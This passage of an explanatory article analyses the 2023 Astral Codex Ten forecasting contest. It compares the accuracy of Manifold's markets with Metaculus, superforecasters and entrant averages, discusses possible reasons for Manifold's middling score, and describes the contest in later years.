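- He compared them with the forecasts of superforecasters in the Blind Mode file, but only those who had given both the S&P 500 and Bitcoin a chance of rising between 30% and 80%.
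- He adjusted the results where he strongly disagreed, and gave the superforecasters less weight on questions where news had come out since they answered.

The filter in the second step relies on financial markets being efficient. If investors could be nearly certain that Bitcoin would rise, they would already have bought it and driven up the price. So a forecaster who answered 95% was probably overconfident, and perhaps about other things too. Karger used two questions with a known range of reasonable answers to decide whom to trust on the other 48.

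On six questions, his final forecast was more than 15 percentage points away from the average of Manifold and his chosen superforecasters. These included whether Trump would tweet, whether inflation would stay above 4% and whether anyone would release "DALL-E, but for videos". His success therefore cannot show how much the Manifold prices helped. Douglas Campbell, who had the highest score in the original results, said he had done little research and had consulted Metaculus on a few questions.

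Under the contest's rules, a site would get the credit for any entry that copied it, so Manifold was itself a contestant. But a market's price changes with every trade, so it has no single forecast to enter. In December 2022 a reader on Astral Codex Ten suggested using the price at a time fixed in advance, such as midnight on February 1, or the average price over a period. Alexander eventually reported a score between the markets' January and February scores.

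### After the contest closed

Contestants could not change their answers after February 1, but the markets stayed open. The price for inflation above 4% fell by half between mid-February and June, to 13%. By April, traders gave Biden a 92% chance of ending the year as the Democratic favourite. The market on Twitter's daily users was still at 68% in October, then dropped sharply after new data suggested a decline. These price changes did not affect the contest's scores, but they show when opinion changed, which a set of answers from January cannot do.

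The markets also gave people a public place to argue about rulings, because traders can comment under each question. On Manifold, whoever creates a market resolves it, and the company steps in only in exceptional cases. The creator can choose yes, no or a percentage in between, or cancel the market and return everyone's mana. In the contest itself, Alexander's ruling was final. Traders argued, for instance, over whether a technology company had really accepted cryptocurrency. Having mana at stake gave them a reason to look closely at the criteria, but also a reason to favour whichever interpretation would earn them mana.

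### Visible prices and Blind Mode

Metaculus hid its combined forecasts during Blind Mode, but Manifold could hardly hide its prices, because traders need to see them to decide whether to buy. Manifold's markets were already trading in early January, so anyone filling in a Blind Mode entry could check the prices.

Over fifty questions, an entrant who knew little about the subjects could have gained a lot by copying Manifold's prices, although copying would not have helped on every question. Ukraine did not capture Luhansk, so the market price in early January, which was often near 50%, was slightly worse than the contestants' average of 44%. Manifold users could also have seen prices by accident, or remembered them from before they decided to enter. If many entrants were influenced by prices in these ways, the Blind Mode average partly reflected the market, and comparing the two would make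 them look more alike than they really were. Similar forecasts are poor evidence that this happened, because both groups were reading the same news.

After January 10, traders could download the Blind Mode answers and see Metaculus's forecasts. Mowshowitz consulted Metaculus throughout, and several of his bets moved Manifold's price towards the Metaculus figure. These bets came too late to affect the February scores, but other traders could have done the same in January. For the 2024 contest, he decided to start with his own blind phase, in which he could look up facts and financial prices but not prediction markets.

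## How accurate were Manifold's prices?

Manifold's prices were more accurate than most of Alexander's readers, but less accurate than every other crowd forecast he tested. On Astral Codex Ten, he ranked individuals and groups as if each had been an entry in the contest:

| Forecast | Percentile |
|---|---|
| Median superforecaster (56 took part) | 70th |
| Returning 2022 winners (average of five) | 88th |
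| Manifold | 89th |
| Average of all participants | 95th |
| Samotsvety, a forecasting team | 98th |
| Metaculus | 99.5th |

The typical superforecaster did only moderately well, but the average of the 56 superforecasters' answers ranked above that of all participants' answers and just below Samotsvety. Only about twenty entrants beat Metaculus. Alexander came 400th in Blind Mode, at the 88th percentile, so his answers were about as accurate as Manifold's prices.

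The percentiles are approximate because Alexander treated the two tracks, which had almost the same median score, as one field and gave each site a score between its January and February scores. One member of Samotsvety made the team's forecasts and showed them to the others. The team could not enter the contest for legal reasons and sent its forecasts in later, so Alexander had to trust that they dated from January. He also published this ranking before he found the ambiguity in the scoring that changed the list of winners.

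### Did trading make the forecast worse?

Alexander considered the 89th percentile good for an individual but surprisingly bad for a market with around 150 participants. He wrote on Astral Codex Ten that the median answer of 150 randomly chosen entrants would have done better. "The market mechanism seems to be subtracting value!" he concluded, and suggested that someone check this.

If all participants' combined answers reached the 95th percentile, as he reports, the claim about random entrants follows fairly easily. Suppose the answers to a question have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points. The average of 150 random answers will then typically fall within about 2 points of the average of all answers, since 25 / √150 ≈ 2. The median is only slightly less stable, so a random group of 150 should usually have scored close to the full group.

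But this would not show that trading was at fault, because the traders and the entrants were different people. One reader guessed that the entrants were simply better forecasters on average. Testing the market mechanism itself would require comparing the market price with the average of probabilities collected from the traders, which Alexander did not have.

### A reader's recalculation

Another reader compared Manifold's prices at the Blind Mode deadline with the mean and median of the entrants' answers. The median scored best, Manifold was close behind, and the mean scored worst. The order was the same under the log score.

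The reader put the likelihood ratio between the median and Manifold at less than two to one. This ratio is the product of the probabilities one forecast gave to what actually happened, divided by the same product for the other forecast. Over fifty questions, a ratio of two is a difference in log score of about 0.014 per question (ln 2 / 50), roughly the same as giving the actual outcome a 70% chance each time instead of 69%.

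The median answer scored better than the mean on all three questions about cities in Ukraine, because it was lower and none of the cities changed hands. For Sevastopol, the median was 25%, nine points below the mean, because a minority of high answers pulled the mean up. The median was four points lower than the mean for Luhansk and three points lower for Zaporizhzhia.

Alexander's finding that the average of all participants beat Manifold is harder to explain. He described that average as a mean, but referred to a median when discussing the 150 random entrants. If his figure for all participants was also a median, the two calculations give the same order and differ at most in the size of the gap. Six percentile points would cover more than 200 entrants, though many of them may have had nearly the same score.

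If he did use the mean, one of the two calculations is probably wrong. The difference in dates can hardly explain the discrepancy, since Alexander's figure for Manifold partly reflected February prices, which should have been better than those in January. The price for Luhansk, for example, fell sharply between early January and mid-February. Mistakes in handling the data were possible. A different reader had to correct a published table of entrants' scores because one column was out of order. The reader who did the recalculation asked what had caused the discrepancy but apparently got no answer.

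Alexander's claim that the market subtracted value is therefore doubtful. Manifold's prices were more likely about as good as the median of the entrants' answers. This is still a poor result for the market, because traders could do as much research as they wanted.

### How much can fifty questions show?

Metaculus's apparently larger lead over Manifold also depended on how a few events turned out. Mowshowitz recorded in *2023 Prediction Evaluations* that in mid-February, Metaculus users gave Ukraine a 13% chance of capturing Luhansk, compared with 28% on Manifold. For the nuclear-plant evacuation, the forecasts were 20% on Metaculus and 40% on Manifold.

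Neither event happened. With these forecasts, Metaculus would beat Manifold by 0.19 in log score on the first question and 0.29 on the second, or 0.48 in total. If both events had happened, Metaculus would have lost by 0.77 and 0.69, or 1.46 in total. These two outcomes therefore change Metaculus's score relative to Manifold's by 1.94. That is nearly three times the largest gap between Manifold and the median over all fifty questions that is consistent with the reader's likelihood ratio.

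The questions were also correlated, since several were about the war in Ukraine. The front hardly moved in 2023, so anyone who had expected little change did well on several questions at once. Fifty correlated questions therefore give less information about skill than fifty independent ones.

The 2022 results are another reason for caution, because market prices ranked well above the average of all entrants that year. Manifold ranked about ten percentile points lower in 2023 than the markets had in 2022, while the average of all entrants ranked eleven points higher. The change from Brier scores to log scores may have helped the average, because averages are seldom extreme. The larger number of entrants can't have made much difference, since 508 people already give a stable average. Luck with the questions could account for much of the rest.

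Alexander applied similar reasoning to individuals, concluding that most winners are around the 90th percentile in skill and also got lucky. His evidence was that the five 2022 winners who entered again did well but on average finished far from the top. Five people are too few to settle this, but luck also affects a site's rank in a single year. The 2023 contest is reasonable evidence that Metaculus was more accurate than Manifold, but weak evidence of how much more accurate.

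### Comparisons on other questions

*Predictive Performance on Metaculus vs. Manifold Markets* (2023) compared the two sites on 64 questions and also found Metaculus more accurate. Metaculus had a mean Brier score of 0.084, compared with 0.107 for Manifold, and did better on 48 of the questions. The scores were averaged over time, so a forecast that stood for a month counted more than one that stood for a day. The analyst also recalculated the difference for 100,000 random samples of 64 questions, drawn from the same set with repeats allowed, and Metaculus came out ahead in all of them.

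This procedure shows that a few unusual questions did not produce the result, but it assumes that the questions are independent and representative. Many were again about Ukraine. All had started on Metaculus before David Glidden, who ran the MetaculusBot account on Manifold, copied them there. Glidden said he chose them by personal preference, with an emphasis on effective altruism and Ukraine. They were therefore the sort of questions that already interested Metaculus users, and far more Metaculus users than Manifold users took part in them. The analyst worked for Metaculus and disclosed this.

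A commenter there looked forward to the Astral Codex Ten questions as a fairer test, since both sites would carry identical questions that neither had picked from its own collection. The contest was better evidence in this respect, and it supported the same conclusion. However, the two comparisons are not fully independent, because both covered the war in Ukraine and many of the same people may have forecast in both.

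Newer comparisons include more sites. *Calibration City*, by the pseudonymous developer wasabipesto, reported in 2025 on 931 markets matched with equivalents across Manifold, Metaculus and two real-money sites, Kalshi and Polymarket. Kalshi led by a few percent, but no site was best on every topic, and Metaculus did best on science. Austin Chen, a co-founder of Manifold, was "slightly peeved" at how low Manifold ranked and hoped its team would find out why. Another project, Manifund's *Comparing Forecasting Platform Accuracy*, had found 43 matching questions on Polymarket, Metaculus and Manifold, but its organisers were still checking the data and had no results to report.

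### Explanations for Manifold's result

One reader thought Manifold's markets gave too much weight to a few people. On question 14, which asked whether China would confirm more than 25 million COVID cases in 2023, a single trader at one point owned most of the YES shares and had pushed the price to about 90%. The trader had plenty of mana but was wrong. The reader argued that large bets are a poor sign of knowledge, because they also depend on how much people can afford to lose, and because bad forecasters tend to be overconfident.

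Mowshowitz's profit suggests that the price stayed high for some time. He spent M400 on NO shares in this market and made a profit of M941, so his shares cost an average of about M0.30 each, which corresponds to a YES price of about 70%.

Metaculus users were less confident. Metaculus' *In 2023 will there be more than 25 million confirmed COVID cases* (2022) lists a baseline score of 25.8 for their combined forecast. If this score is from January 12, the date set for scoring a single forecast, they gave yes about a 40% chance. Manifold's log score on this question would then have been 0.69 lower than Metaculus' at a price of 70%, and 1.79 lower at a price of 90%. Averaged over the fifty questions, these differences are 0.014 and 0.036.

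A single stubborn trader could therefore have hurt Manifold's score by as much as it trailed the median in the reader's recalculation. But the contest's entrants also did badly on question 14, probably because many didn't know that China had stopped reporting cases. So the market's mistake better explains part of its gap with Metaculus than its gap with the entrants.

Manifold's small size is another possible reason. A Manifold user argued that the site was much smaller at the start of 2023 and had since become more accurate, but also thought Metaculus had structural advantages. The trader counts for Manifold's contest markets cover the whole year, so they don't show how many people had traded by January. In the 64-question comparison, some Manifold markets went stale, and one commenter thought some had received fewer than ten trades. However, the analyst didn't see a clear tendency for Manifold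 to do better on questions with more forecasts.

Tied-up mana explains less, because it mostly keeps unlikely events a few points too high, and such errors barely lower the score. If an event does not happen, a price of 4% instead of 2% lowers the log score by only 0.02 on that question. Larger errors offered much larger profits. Mowshowitz, for example, made a profit of more than half his stake on the nuclear-plant question. However, a trader with M500 could not correct many such prices at once and hold the bets until the end of the year, so the shortage of mana may have made the site's small size more of a problem.

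Alexander's description of Metaculus suggests a fourth explanation. He wrote that the site gives more weight to forecasters with good records, whereas Manifold gives more weight to people who bet more. Successful traders on Manifold earn more mana to bet with, but traders can also buy it. Weighting by past record may have helped Metaculus in the contest, but it cannot fully explain the site's advantage. In *Predictive Performance on Metaculus vs. Manifold Markets*, a simpler Metaculus forecast that did not favour people with good records also beat Manifold. The analyst thought Metaculus might have more serious users because it was less fun.

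Play money is probably not the main problem. *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (2025) cites earlier research suggesting that motivated, knowledgeable traders matter more than financial rewards, and notes that Manifold beat more traditional prediction markets on the 2022 US midterm elections. Real-money markets can also be less accurate than other forecasting methods. In Good Judgment's *Testing Polymarket’s “Most Accurate” Claim*, superforecasters had an average Brier score (lower is better) of 0.135 on decisions by four central banks, against 0.159 for Polymarket. The comparison covered 1,756 daily forecasts, but many concerned the same meetings, and Good Judgment is the superforecasters' own company.

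### Were the prices too high?

Manifold's February prices were too high for several events that did not happen. *Are Manifold prediction markets well-calibrated?*, a later study of resolved yes-or-no markets from across the site, suggested that this was a general problem with young markets. Prices are well calibrated if, for example, events priced at 40% happen about 40% of the time. Three days after markets opened, prices were on average about 8 percentage points too high. The gap shrank to about 6 points halfway through a market's life and to 1 point by three days before it resolved.

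Some of this gap may come from how the author selected markets. The study left out markets that resolved within a week of opening. A market on whether something will happen by a deadline can resolve yes as soon as it happens, but usually can't resolve no until the deadline. Leaving out quick resolutions therefore tends to remove yes outcomes, which makes the remaining prices look too high. A reader pointed out that the filters used information nobody had at the time of the forecast. The author agreed and decided to turn the post back into a draft.

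Some of the remaining bias may come from markets very different from the contest's. More than 6,000 of the study's markets were about New Year's resolutions for 2024, and only 16% of these resolved yes. *Crowds Believe in You* (2026) also found that Manifold's prices overestimate how often people achieve their own goals. In such markets, the person who creates the question usually controls the outcome and often reports it.

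Some contest prices were too high and others too low. In mid-February, Manifold's price for Trump tweeting again was 62%, against 72% on Metaculus, and he did tweet once. Its price for Bitcoin ending above $30,000 was also too low in hindsight.

*How manipulable are prediction markets?* includes a chart in which Manifold's prices up to November 2023 are generally well calibrated. This is compatible with a middling result in the contest, because forecasts can be well calibrated and still contain little information. About 36% of the markets in the calibration study resolved yes. Someone who gave each market a 36% chance would be perfectly calibrated, but would have a Brier score of 0.36 × 0.64 = 0.23, barely better than the 0.25 for giving each a 50% chance.

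### The contest after 2023

Metaculus took over the contest in 2024 at Alexander's invitation. Metaculus' *ACX 2024 Prediction Contest* (2024) had 42 questions and $2,500 in prizes, including $1,000 for first place and $200 for fifth. Entrants could revise their forecasts until January 21, when Metaculus recorded them for the ranking. The site hid its combined forecasts until February 1. It dropped a question about a crewed flight around the moon after NASA announced the mission would not fly in 2024.

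Mowshowitz noted in *2024 ACX Predictions* that Manifold also listed the 2024 questions, so the two sites could have been compared again. In a Manifold market on whether Manifold would beat Metaculus this time, 17 traders put the chance at 18%. The market's creator promised to use Alexander's analysis, or the next best source if he did not write one, but nobody seems to have published a comparison for 2024.

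The new arrangement made such a comparison less informative. In 2023, thousands of people entered through a form that belonged to neither site, so Alexander could rank both sites against the same outside group. From 2024, the entrants were Metaculus forecasters, so a percentile for Manifold would rank it against Metaculus's own users.

The prize pool rose to $10,000 for the 2025 contest, which had a deadline of January 31, according to Metaculus. Alexander announced in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 419* that Wildeford had won against 2,974 other participants. Wildeford also placed 20th in 2022 and near the top of Full Mode in 2023, and these results together are better evidence of skill than a single win.

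The 2026 edition again offered $10,000, and some of its questions came from readers. Entrants could keep updating their forecasts after the deadline, but those updates counted only on Metaculus's own leaderboard, not in the contest.
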